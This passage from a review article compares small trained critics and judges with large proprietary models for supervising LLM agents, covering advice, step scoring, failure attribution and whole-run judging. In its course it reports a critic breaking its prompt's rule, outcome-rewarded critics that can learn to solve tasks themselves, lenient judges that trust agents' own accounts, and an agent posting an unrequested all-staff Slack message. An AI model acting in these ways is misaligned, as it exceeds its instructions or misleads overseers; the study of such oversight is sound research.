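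| Opus's instructions | Average share of patch copied | Patches at least 30% copied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level | 1% | 1 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Detailed | 32% | 23 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

In one Django task, Opus wrote out the current and corrected versions of a function, and the agent copied the corrected version into its patch and passed the tests. In a task on Sphinx, a documentation tool, Opus left open whether to modify existing code or add a new class. The agent chose the class, wrote 46 lines around it and failed. The official fix contained no such class. The agent relied on Opus to design the fix in both tasks, but Opus hadn't finished the design in the Sphinx task.

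Small critics trained to imitate Opus's advice helped the agent much less than Opus did. In earlier experiments that gave every agent a second attempt if its first ended without a submission, CWM-32B solved 29.2% of the tasks alone, 51.4% with high-level advice from Opus, and 65.0% with detailed advice from Opus. With an 8-billion-parameter critic distilled from Opus's high-level critiques, it solved 33.0%, and with one distilled from the detailed critiques, 32.0%. Opus's detailed critiques helped the agent far more than its high-level ones, but training the small critic on them instead brought no improvement. The small critic could learn the form of a detailed critique without knowing what the right code was.

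Criticism points to evidence of a mistake, but a critic that supplies content the agent was supposed to work out is solving part of the task. For example, "Your edit has created the same method twice" is criticism, while "Replace the method with these four lines" is part of the solution. "The cause is in this function" falls between the two, because it contains no code but may give the agent the hardest thing to find. The count of copied lines doesn't include this kind of help, so it understates how much of the solution Opus gave away under the high-level prompt.

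The trained small critic also broke the prompt's rule against telling the agent where to look. In a task on sympy, a mathematics library, a failed import kept the agent from running anything. The critic advised it to work around the import, then named a file and a line number as the location of the "key issue". The agent submitted a correct patch five steps later. The critic may have found that line by reading the run, or training on other sympy tasks may have helped.

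A useful experiment would give the actor three versions of the same critique: one with only the verdict, one that adds the evidence for the error, and one that adds the guidance. If most of the benefit appeared only with the guidance, the critic would mainly be contributing ability at the task. If the evidence were enough, a small critic could probably provide much of the benefit, because the distilled model came closest to Opus at recognizing errors.

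This distinction may also explain why small critics looked better in customer service. When the policy forbids a refund to a travel certificate and the customer has only one eligible payment method, pointing out the error is almost enough to show the agent what to do, whereas software bugs rarely leave so few options.

### Rewarding advice by its results

Imitating a stronger model isn't the only way to train a critic. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* describes a method called Caddie, which rewards a 4-billion-parameter critic when the actor succeeds after reading its advice. At some point in a run, the critic writes 16 pieces of advice. The actor continues from that same point once with each, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. Each piece of advice then gets a training signal

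Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − m)/s

where Rᵢ is its score, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores. If 4 of the 16 continuations succeed, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43, so the advice that preceded a success gets +1.73 and the rest gets −0.58. Bad advice can still get credit for a lucky run. But all 16 continuations start from the same situation, and over many such comparisons the luck should average out.

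The trained critic was compared with Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from 2026 that was only prompted to act as a critic. On MuSiQue, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages, a 4-billion-parameter actor got 21.6% right alone, 29.1% with Kimi K3's advice and 46.9% with the trained critic's advice. The trained critic also helped larger actors that it had not trained with. It raised Qwen3.8-27B from 46.6% to 55.9%, while Kimi K3's advice lowered it to 41.1%.

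A large model can therefore give worse advice than a small trained one, but this test suited the trained critic. It had been trained on the same kind of question, and the benchmark accepts only answers that match a reference almost exactly, so part of what it learned may have been when to stop searching and how to word an answer. Kimi K3 had no such training. As an actor it scored only 38.6%, below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, which suggests that scores on this test were not a very good measure of general capability.

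Customer service provides a better test because the critics had not trained on it. With Qwen3.8-27B as the actor, success rates on τ³-bench, a successor of τ-bench, were:

| Critic | Retail (40 tasks) | Airline (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Caddie, trained on Wikipedia searches | 58.1% | 78.1% |

The critics are about equal on retail. On the airline tasks, the trained critic leads by nearly 16 points, but that is about three tasks out of 20, and the published standard errors capture only variation between repetitions. With a 4-billion-parameter actor, the trained critic led in both domains, by 8 and 9 points. Caddie is a promising result for small critics, but it compares them with an open-weight model. Nobody has yet shown that they would beat a current proprietary critic in the same tests.

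In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to proprietary actors. They trained small Qwen models to advise cheap actors, then used the trained advisors with expensive ones. On a tax calculation test, an advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini as the actor raised the score of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 problems, so the true gain is quite uncertain. Before training, the advisor had lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score from 64.8% to 52.0%.

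The benefit was much smaller when the actor already had the relevant knowledge. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, a trained advisor raised GPT-4o mini's text-similarity score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. For coding agents, Asawa and colleagues aimed at speed. With the advisor, Gemini 3 Pro solved as many tasks in 26.3 steps per task instead of 31.7, a 17% reduction. The 24.6% reduction in their abstract matches the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. These experiments show that a small model can give useful advice to a much stronger one, but they don't compare small advisors with large proprietary ones.

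Rewarding a critic for the actor's success can also teach the critic to solve the task instead of giving advice. If a mathematics problem needs no tools or outside information, the critic gets the highest reward by working out the answer and telling the actor to copy it. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* warns of this and recommends the method for tasks that the actor can finish only by taking further steps in the environment. A small critic trained this way on self-contained problems would have to solve them as well as a large one does, so it would lose the advantage of only having to criticize.

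## Judging single steps and finding the one that caused a failure

A critic doesn't need to give advice if the actor can propose several actions at once. It can score the proposals, and the system carries out the one with the highest score. In the airline example, the actor might propose to cancel the ticket, decline the request or ask why the customer can't travel. A critic that ranks the cancellation last prevents the mistake. Papers often call a model trained to score steps a process reward model. Judging single steps is also useful after a run has failed, when an engineer wants to know which of fifty steps caused the failure.

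Without training for these tasks, small models are clearly worse than the best proprietary models at both. After such training, several have matched or beaten some proprietary models, but often on tests that closely resemble their training data.

### What counts as a wrong step

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps of 1,000 agent runs. Five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, produced the runs on 200 tasks from four existing benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles), GAIA (research questions that require web searches and files), BFCL (sequences of tool calls) and τ²-Bench (customer service).

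A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. In the airline example, looking up the reservation would get +1, restating the customer's request would get 0, and telling her that she qualifies would get −1. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or turns to something unrelated. The cancellation call would therefore get −1.

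This rule keeps the labels consistent, but it means one judgement can determine the labels of many steps. A critic that overlooks the false promise will probably also approve everything that follows from it. Fan and colleagues therefore report two measures. Step accuracy is the share of steps on which the critic's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the critic and the annotators give their first −1 to the same step, or in which neither finds an error.

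Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.767). They could see labels suggested by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may have influenced them. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Any influence was probably modest, since the final labels match those of the three models on only 67–72% of steps. Such influence also can't explain the benchmark's main result, because the best critic, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, was not one of those three models.

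### Untrained critics on the same steps

Fan and colleagues gave 20 models the same prompt and trained none of them for the job. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Critic | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0 | 57.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8 | 61.1 |
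| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6 | 65.8 |

The best small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is about 13 points behind Gemini 3 Flash on step accuracy but only 2.5 points behind GPT-5.2 with reasoning. The gap depends heavily on which proprietary model is used for comparison, even though both date from late 2025.

Open weights do not explain the small models' lower scores. The benchmark groups DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 with the models accessed through an API, but the weights of both can be downloaded. Kimi-K2.5, which is far too large to count as a small model, scored 75.9% and 62.4% with reasoning, better than any version of GPT-5.2 in the test.

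The step accuracies are less impressive when compared with a baseline that calls every step correct, which would score about 63% based on the published step counts. Qwen3-30B-A3B beats this baseline by about 6 points and Gemini 3 Flash by about 19. On BFCL, where most steps are correct, the baseline would score about 77%, more than Qwen3-30B-A3B (73.2%) and all three versions of GPT-5.2. Both Gemini and Qwen3-30B-A3B approve too many steps. Fan and colleagues attribute most of the difference in accuracy between the two to Qwen's greater leniency, which means that Qwen typically errs by approving incorrect steps.

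The gap also varies by task. In customer service, Qwen3-30B-A3B located the first error in 61.6% of runs and Gemini in 63.6%, a difference of 5 runs in 250. GPT-5.2 with reasoning located it in 53.6%. This fits the AWS experiment, where untrained small critics did well at checking actions against an airline's or a shop's policy. On BFCL, however, Qwen3-30B-A3B located the first error in 35.2% of runs and Gemini in 64.0%. Small models also lost more accuracy on harder questions. From HotpotQA to GAIA, step accuracy fell by 22.8 points for Qwen3-4B and by 2.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning.

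Step verdicts can also help a critic choose among finished attempts. In a test on GAIA, each critic received eight attempts at every question. Qwen3-30B-A3B with reasoning picked a correct attempt for 35.9% of questions when it took the first one it judged successful, and for 50.9% when it used its step labels to choose among all those it judged successful. Gemini 3 Flash gained much less, going from 56.6% to 58.5%. Taking the most common answer, without a critic, scored 49.1%. The percentages fit a set of 53 questions, so the small critic's lead over this vote was one question.

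### Choosing among proposed actions

An agent can't always make several attempts and keep the best. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *WEB-SHEPHERD*, give the example of an agent that books a non-refundable plane ticket eight times so that a critic can pick the best booking. The critic has to choose before each action instead, and they trained small critics to do this for web agents.

Their training data pairs good actions with bad ones. The preferred actions are those people took while carrying out tasks on real websites. For each one, language models proposed alternatives on the same page, and up to five of these became the rejected actions. But a rejected action may be just as good as the preferred one. For example, one agent might click on a search box before typing, while another might type into it directly. The researchers used rules to filter out such cases, but probably missed some.

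The finished critic, Web-Shepherd, first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then judges whether each of the L items is complete, in progress or not done. The score uses the probabilities the model gives to these answers:

r(o, a) = (1/L) Σₗ [P(item l complete) + 0.5 · P(item l in progress)]

Suppose the checklist is to find a camera, filter by price and add one to the basket. If the critic gives the three items probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0 for "complete" and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 for "in progress", the items score 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and the action scores their average, 0.5. Because the score is continuous, it can separate two actions even when the critic would give the same answers in words for both.

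To test the critics, the researchers mixed each preferred action with four rejected ones. On tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, the 8-billion-parameter critic ranked the preferred action first at every step in 85% of runs. With a checklist, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each did so in 15% of runs. The paper's introduction compares the 85% with 5% for GPT-4o-mini, but the 5% is that model's result without a checklist. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 20 runs, though 17 against 3 is too large a difference to be luck.

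The live test used 165 tasks from WebArena-lite. At each step the actor proposed five actions, and the system carried out the one that the critic scored highest. Success rates were:

| Critic | GPT-4o-mini as actor | GPT-4o as actor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64% | 31.52% |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 24.24% | 26.67% |
| Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.12% | 36.97% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55% | 39.39% |

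The trained critic's advantage over GPT-4o-mini as the critic was 10.3 points, or 17 tasks. The abstract gives it as 10.9 points, which is actually the gain over having no critic. If the two sets of runs are treated as independent, the 10.3-point advantage is about 2.1 standard errors, and the 12.7-point advantage with GPT-4o as the actor is about 2.5. The trained critic was therefore very probably better. But GPT-4o-mini was a cheap proprietary model from 2024, and in the left-hand column it was also the actor. Kim and colleagues didn't report a live test with a stronger proprietary critic.

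The critic's written feedback also served as guidance. When an action scored lower than the previous one, the actor read the feedback and revised the action. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate by 4.2 points to 27.88%, compared with a gain of 10.9 points when the critic chose among five proposals. The difference fits the finding from coding agents that a small critic recognizes errors better than it explains how to fix them. Five proposals also give the actor more chances to include a good action, which may explain part of the difference.

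### Invented mistakes and real ones

Anyone who trains a step critic needs examples of wrong actions, which are scarce because most collections of computer use contain demonstrations by people who knew what they were doing. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, solved this by turning correct actions on phones, websites and desktop computers into four kinds of mistake:

- The agent doesn't notice how the screen has changed. It types before clicking on the text field, repeats a click that has already worked, or keeps scrolling at the end of a page.
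- The agent lands on an unexpected screen and does anything except go back. To create these cases, the researchers looked for another run that had passed through a similar-looking screen and inserted the step that came next in that run.
- The agent stops too early or continues after finishing.
- The agent performs the right kind of action on the wrong button or field.

GPT-4o was then given the error and wrote an explanation for each example. The finished dataset had about 160,000 correct and 150,000 wrong actions. Wu and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read screenshots, first on the explanations and then by reinforcement learning. Most of the reward was for the right verdict, and a small part was for a verdict that matched the model's own explanation.

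Training a critic on invented mistakes worked better than training it on mistakes found by a large model. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 correct actions and 50,000 wrong ones, invented mistakes raised accuracy from 58.3% to 60.0%, while actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong lowered it to 55.4%. A model that often mislabels actions can therefore make a critic worse when its labels are used for training.

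For the main test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposed actions. Human experts judged them because a task can have more than one good next action. Half of the 738 actions are correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Critic | Mobile (438) | Desktop (152) | Web (148) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 58.5% | 61.2% | 54.7% | 58.3% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 70.8% | 65.8% | 62.2% | 68.0% |
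| GPT-5 | 69.2% | 73.7% | 59.5% | 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3% | 74.3% | 64.2% | 66.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.3% | 67.1% | 66.2% | 67.6% |

OS-Oracle-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, matched three leading proprietary models of 2025 overall. It beat GPT-5 on mobile tasks by about 7 actions out of 438, which could easily be luck, and trailed it by 8 points on desktop tasks.

OS-Oracle-7B and GPT-5 are equally accurate, but GPT-5 appears to be stricter. OS-Oracle-7B has an F1 of 72.8%, compared with 67.9% for GPT-5. If correct actions are the positives, as the other models' scores suggest, these figures imply that OS-Oracle-7B passes about 86% of correct actions and half of wrong ones, while GPT-5 passes about 67% of correct actions and 31% of wrong ones. OS-Oracle-7B's higher F1 therefore comes from its leniency. If a wrong click could delete a file, GPT-5 would be the safer critic,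 provided the agent could cope with more false alarms.

In live tests, the agent had up to three chances to replace an action that the critic rejected. As the critic, OS-Oracle-7B raised the success rate of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open-weight agent, from 29.2% to 31.0% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. GPT-4o tended to make the same agent perform worse. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the only proprietary critic in these tests.

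Researchers can also collect real mistakes from agents. Wang, Fu and colleagues at Xiaomi (2026) did this for *GAIA*, a training system unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, by having two UI-TARS agents act on tasks with known solutions. They labeled an action correct if it matched the recorded one and wrong otherwise. These labels are sometimes unfair. On many phone screens, an agent can go back by tapping an arrow or using the system's Back button, but only the recorded action counts as correct.

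The Xiaomi critic, also based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gives each of eight proposals a probability of being correct. This small critic helped proprietary actors as well as open ones. On AndroidControl, a benchmark of phone tasks, it raised the share of correct steps from 13.2% to 18.8% for GPT-4o and from 62.4% to 66.0% for Doubao, a proprietary agent from ByteDance. These results don't include a comparison with a proprietary critic.

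### Finding the decisive error

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show why failure attribution, the task of finding the step that caused a failure, is difficult. A system of several agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024, and it gave the wrong answer. At step 2, the web-search agent downloaded a file with the wrong date, but the mistake was not visible in the log until step 11. A program crash at step 6 looked like the cause. Qwen3-8B, which was not trained for this task, attributed the failure to the crash. Claude Sonnet 4 pointed to a possible earlier cause, and AgenTracer-8B, the critic that the researchers had trained, identified step 2.

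The step to find is the decisive error, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = min { t : Ω(τ) = 0 and Ω(R(τ, t, a′ₜ)) = 1 }

Here τ is the run, and Ω is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. R replays the run from step t with the corrected action a′ₜ. The decisive error can come after the first mistake, because correcting a harmless mistake, like opening the wrong reservation before the right one, would not change the outcome.

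The definition can also be used to produce labels. A large open-weight model, DeepSeek-R1, read each failed run together with the correct solution. It proposed a correction for the first step, and the system continued from there. If the run still failed, the model proposed a correction for the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. The researchers also took successful runs, corrupted one action and kept the cases that then failed. Together, the two methods produced over 2,000 examples from six multi-agent systems.

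Replaying is cheaper than human labelling but less certain. Agents behave somewhat randomly, so a replay can succeed by luck, and the method would then wrongly identify a harmless step as the cause of the failure. A correction written by a model with access to the solution may also give the agents a hint they could not have had. DeepSeek-R1 had instructions not to reveal the complete solution, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

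Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these examples by reinforcement learning. An answer in the required format earned the reward

R = ½ · exp(−(t̂ − t*)²/2) + ½ · [right agent]

where t̂ is the step the critic named, and the bracket is 1 if it named the agent responsible and 0 otherwise. The exponential is 1 for the exact step, 0.61 for a neighbouring one and 0.14 for one two steps away. This partial credit tells the critic that it is getting close, which matters at the start of training, when it rarely finds the exact step.

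The main test was Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people had marked the agent and the step responsible. Zhang and colleagues give its size as 127 runs, but their percentages fit 58 runs from a system designed by hand and 126 from automatically designed ones, 184 in total. Each critic faced the runs both with and without the correct answer to the task. The percentages of runs in which it named the exact step were:

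| Critic | Handcrafted, with answer | Handcrafted, without | Automated, with answer | Automated, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.2 | 19.0 | 40.7 | 38.8 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 20.7 | 20.7 | 42.9 | 37.3 |

The paper emphasizes AgenTracer-8B's larger margins, 26.0 points over GPT-4.1 and 12.2 over Claude Sonnet 4. These are for naming the agent at fault in the handcrafted runs, when the models are given the correct answer to the task. Naming the agent is much easier than finding the exact step, since a system has only a few agents but may take dozens of steps. For the exact step in the same setting, AgenTracer-8B leads GPT-4.1 by 17.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.4.

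In practice, critics usually don't have the correct answer, and without it AgenTracer-8B loses its lead over Claude. It found the step that caused the failure in one more of the handcrafted runs than Claude did, and in about two fewer of the automated ones. Each found it in about 60 of the 184 runs overall. The small critic therefore matched Claude, a proprietary model from May 2025, and clearly beat GPT-4.1, from April 2025. However, it pointed to the wrong step in about two-thirds of the runs, so it can't replace an engineer's reading of the log.

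Claude Sonnet 4 already matched AgenTracer-8B, so any newer proprietary model that is even slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4 at this task would be ahead of both. A test of 184 runs might not detect such a lead, because the difference between two critics with these scores has a standard error of nearly 5 points if their results are independent. On that assumption, detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80% probability would take roughly 1,400 runs. Fewer would be enough if both critics tended to succeed on the same runs.

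Zhang and colleagues also gave the critic's reasoning to three multi-agent systems as guidance for their next attempt. This guidance improved their results by 4.8% to 14.2% over three rounds. Two established self-correction methods, both running on GPT-4.1, did worse, and one lowered a system's score on GAIA by up to 5.5%. The methods differed as well as the critics, so this comparison can't show that GPT-4.1 is the worse critic. The systems also received guidance only after runs known to have failed.

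### A score that requires open weights

A small model can score steps without any training as a critic if its developer has released two versions of it. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning with a reference version from before. Reinforcement learning usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference version. For the best possible model under that objective,

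π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β)

Here π* and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference versions give to action a in situation s, and β is the strength of the penalty. A is the advantage of the action, meaning how much more it can be expected to achieve than the situation promised beforehand. Taking logarithms gives

A(s, a) = β · log[π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)]

Oh and colleagues call this the progress advantage. In practice, the "action" is a single token (a word or part of a word) in the agent's log. If the trained version gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference version gives it 0.10, the logarithm of their ratio is 1.1, which suggests that the token helps. If the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.20, the logarithm is −1.4. Adding or averaging these values over a step gives the step's score, and a very low score suggests that the step may have caused the failure.

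Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward itself, but this works only if each action determines the next situation. That is true when a model writes a proof, but an agent can't be certain what a customer will reply. The advantage avoids this problem because it averages over the possible replies.

The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained model, so it is only approximate for real models. It measures progress towards whatever the training rewarded, which may not include following a particular airline's policy. The researchers also chose the best way of combining token values separately for each application, so their results are probably somewhat better than a user could expect.

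Computing this score requires the probability that each version gives to every token in the log. A proprietary interface that returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities. Even if it reported them for the current model, the user would also need the reference version. Most developers don't release that version, so Oh and colleagues worked only with public pairs, such as Qwen3.5-9B and its base version. The owner of a proprietary model could still compute the score internally.

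On Who&When, the progress advantage came close to the step accuracy of AgenTracer-8B, a model trained specifically for failure attribution. This is a modest standard because AgenTracer-8B often identifies the wrong step. But the progress advantage required no labelled failures, so a team with two public versions of a small model could try it on its own logs right away.

### How much comes from familiar data?

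AgenTracer-8B provides the clearest measurement, because Zhang and colleagues also tested it on runs held out from their own collection. When the models weren't given the correct answer, its step accuracy on those runs was higher than Claude Sonnet 4's by 7.8 points for programming, 11.6 for mathematics and 5.8 for general agent tasks. On Who&When, whose logs come from other systems, it was 1.7 points higher on one part and 1.5 lower on the other. Nearly all of its lead over Claude therefore seems to come from familiar data. Training still improved the model's performance on the unfamiliar Who&When logs, where the untrained Qwen3-8B found the decisive step in only about 9 of the 184 runs.

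The Xiaomi critic helped most when it judged the two UI-TARS agents whose mistakes it was trained on. On GUI-Odyssey, another benchmark of phone tasks, it raised their share of correct steps by 13.0 and 17.3 points, compared with 3.1 to 4.6 points for GPT-4o, Doubao and Qwen2.5-VL. This is what one would expect if the critic had learned how particular agents tend to act, though the UI-TARS agents may also have had more good actions among their eight proposals.

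The evidence on OS-Oracle-7B is mixed. Mobile tasks make up 58% of its training data, and the mobile test, where it did best, comes from the same two collections as much of that data. But the desktop test also belongs to the same family as about 73,000 of its training examples, and Wu and colleagues found that it performed well below GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on that test.

Web-Shepherd, an 8-billion-parameter critic, is the exception. Its training tasks came from websites in the Mind2Web collection, yet it ranked every step correctly in 85% of runs on WebArena's unfamiliar sites, compared with 51–61% on Mind2Web. Its advantage therefore didn't depend on having seen the sites, but it had learned from thousands of human demonstrations of web browsing, which GPT-4o hadn't been given for this purpose.

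Training can also narrow the gap on AgentProcessBench. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled runs, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%, about what GPT-5.2-Chat scores on the whole benchmark. But each task appears in five runs, and they don't mention keeping a task's runs together when they split the data, so the model may have trained on other attempts at the test tasks.

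A critic's familiarity with its test data is less of a problem for a company than for a researcher. A critic trained on the logs of the company's own agent would have the same advantage in daily use, because the tools, policy and kinds of mistake would stay the same. The Xiaomi results suggest that much of this advantage could disappear when the company replaces the actor, so the company should test the critic again on the new actor's runs.

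## Judging whole runs

Developers have to know that a run failed before looking for the step that caused the failure. They also need a verdict on each whole run to measure how often an agent succeeds or to choose runs good enough to train on. A critic that gives these verdicts is usually called a judge. It works from the record of the run, which contains the request, the agent's actions and what appeared on the screen after each action.

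The best small open-weight judges of 2026 score close to proprietary models released in the same months, and match them on some tests. But even when the scores are similar, the small judges often make different mistakes, and they tend to approve more failed runs.

### Why runs are hard to judge

For AgentRewardBench, the web benchmark mentioned earlier, Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks. Six experts answered three questions about each run: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress.

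The programs that normally score these tasks approved only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. For example, a program written for the task of making an offer on a Google Pixel phone may accept only one listing when another would also do. Language models approved more of the successful runs, but also more failed ones. Of the runs the programs approved, 83.8% had succeeded, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o, the highest of the language models, and 67.7% for Llama 3.3 70B, which is open-weight but not small.

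One experiment suggests that the judge approved failed runs because it relied largely on the agent's own account of what it had done. The researchers gave the judge, GPT-4o mini, the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied whether it also saw the final page as text, as a screenshot, as both or not at all. In every version, between 60.7% and 64.5% of the runs it approved had succeeded.

A long run also produces more screenshots than a judge can read at full size. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on phone tasks. GPT-5-mini judged 91.2% of runs correctly when it saw 16 screenshots at a quarter of their resolution. With 192 screenshots at a sixty-fourth of their resolution, which cost about the same, it judged 86.6% correctly. However, skipping screenshots is safe only if the skipped ones don't contain the mistake.

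### Completed work that answers a different request

In one recorded run on a Mac, the task was to make a logo with a triangular accent. Early in the 115 steps, the agent made a pentagon instead. It then did the recolouring and export as requested, so the result looked finished. A judge can catch the error only by comparing the shape on the screen with the wording of the request.

The example comes from *AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark with the same lead author as AgentRewardBench. People, not agents, recorded the runs. They wrote pairs of closely related requests and carried out both requests in each pair on Windows, Linux or macOS. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own request and as a failure when paired with the other one. The median run has 121 steps.

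Reviewers removed 327 of the 850 supposed successes because they could not resolve their doubts, which shows that people find judging runs hard too. That left 523 successes and 850 failures.

With this design, recognizing finished work doesn't help a critic judge a run. When the researchers withheld the request, the open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B approved 519 of 524 runs. With the request and only the last screenshot, balanced accuracy was 49.1%, no better than guessing. With the request and the list of actions but no screenshots, it was 57.7%.

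The researchers set aside 162 runs for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open-weight models judged every run eight times each. A run went into the harder subset (528 runs) if at most 18 of the 24 verdicts were right, and otherwise into the easier one (683 runs). Some judges then received the whole run in one request, while others used tools to open the parts they wanted. The balanced accuracies, in percent, were:

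| Judge | Weights | Harder, with tools | Harder, one request | Easier, with tools | Easier, one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | proprietary | 80.9 | 68.6 | 92.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 77.7 | 77.4 | 86.3 | 88.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | proprietary | 76.0 | – | 94.6 | – |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | open | 70.4 | 77.6 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | proprietary | 69.2 | 66.5 | 91.2 | 94.0 |
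| Claude Haiku 4.5 | proprietary | 52.2 | – | 87.7 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | open | – | 70.3 | – | 91.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open | 46.8 | 60.1 | 87.5 | 86.6 |

If every judge has to use tools, the small open models do clearly worse. Qwen 3.6 27B trails GPT-5.5 by 10.5 points on the harder subset, about four standard errors if their results are independent. But tools helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Qwen, and a user would run each model in the set-up that suits it. The gap is then 3.3 points, or 1.4 standard errors, which could be luck. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 27B all date from April 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February, so Qwen was compared with models of about the same age.

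Qwen 3.6 27B has the highest score on the easier subset. Across both subsets, the published figures imply a balanced accuracy of about 88.5% for Qwen with one request and about 87% for GPT-5.5 with tools.

Dividing the runs by difficulty may even have worked against Qwen. The harder subset contains the runs that three open-weight models, one of them a larger Qwen, often misjudged. A judge that tends to make the same mistakes as those models would do worse on that subset and better on the easier one. Lù and colleagues found that the ranking of judges hardly changed when only one of the three models was used to divide the runs. But all three have open weights, so this check can't rule out a bias against open models in general.

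Not all small open models do well. Gemma 4 31B did worse than the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B, and with tools it scored below chance on the harder subset. Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper proprietary model, scored barely above chance.

### Similar scores, opposite mistakes

On the harder subset, GPT-5.5 with tools approved 71.8% of the successful runs and rejected 90.0% of the failed ones. Qwen 3.6 27B with one request approved 93.8% of the successful runs and rejected 61.5% of the failed ones. Qwen approved nearly four times as many failed runs as GPT-5.5, which rejected more than four times as many successful runs as Qwen.

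This difference matters more than the 3.3 points to someone collecting training examples. If half the runs were successes, 88% of the runs GPT-5.5 approved would be actual successes, compared with 71% for Qwen. Someone using a judge to find failures for human review would also prefer GPT-5.5, unless the reviewers had no time to check its false alarms.

Qwen may be just as good at telling the two kinds of run apart and simply more lenient. Signal detection theory offers a way to estimate this. Suppose that a judge forms a score for each run, that the scores of successful and failed runs follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge approves every run above some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

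d′ = z(share of successful runs approved) − z(share of failed runs approved)

where z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. The distance is 1.86 for GPT-5.5 and 1.83 for Qwen, so under these assumptions nearly all of the difference between them is strictness. Whether a user could make Qwen stricter without losing more good runs than the formula predicts is another matter. The judges returned only a verdict and a rough level of confidence, so there was no fine-grained score on which to set a different threshold.

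AgentHorizon also leaves out many ordinary failures, such as agents that crash, stall or repeat themselves. Its failed runs are competent work that answers a slightly different request. The results therefore mainly measure how well a judge checks details, and a company whose agent mostly fails in cruder ways might see smaller differences between judges.

### Actions nobody asked for

Some runs achieve the goal but also take actions that weren't requested. In one AgentHorizon case involving the project-management tool Trello and the messaging service Slack, the run completed the requested workflow but also posted an update to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 approved the run, and GPT-5.5 rejected it. A judge that only checks whether each requested item was completed will miss such an action.

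The judges also had to say what kind of failure they had found. The table gives the percentage of cases in which a judge rejected the run and named the right kind, always with tools:

| Judge | Main goal missed (273 runs) | Harmful side effect (232 runs) | Request misunderstood (339 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.7 | 24.1 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8 | 12.1 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.5 | 7.3 | 87.3 |
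| Qwen 3.6 27B | 60.4 | 5.6 | 74.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0 | 0.0 | 27.1 |

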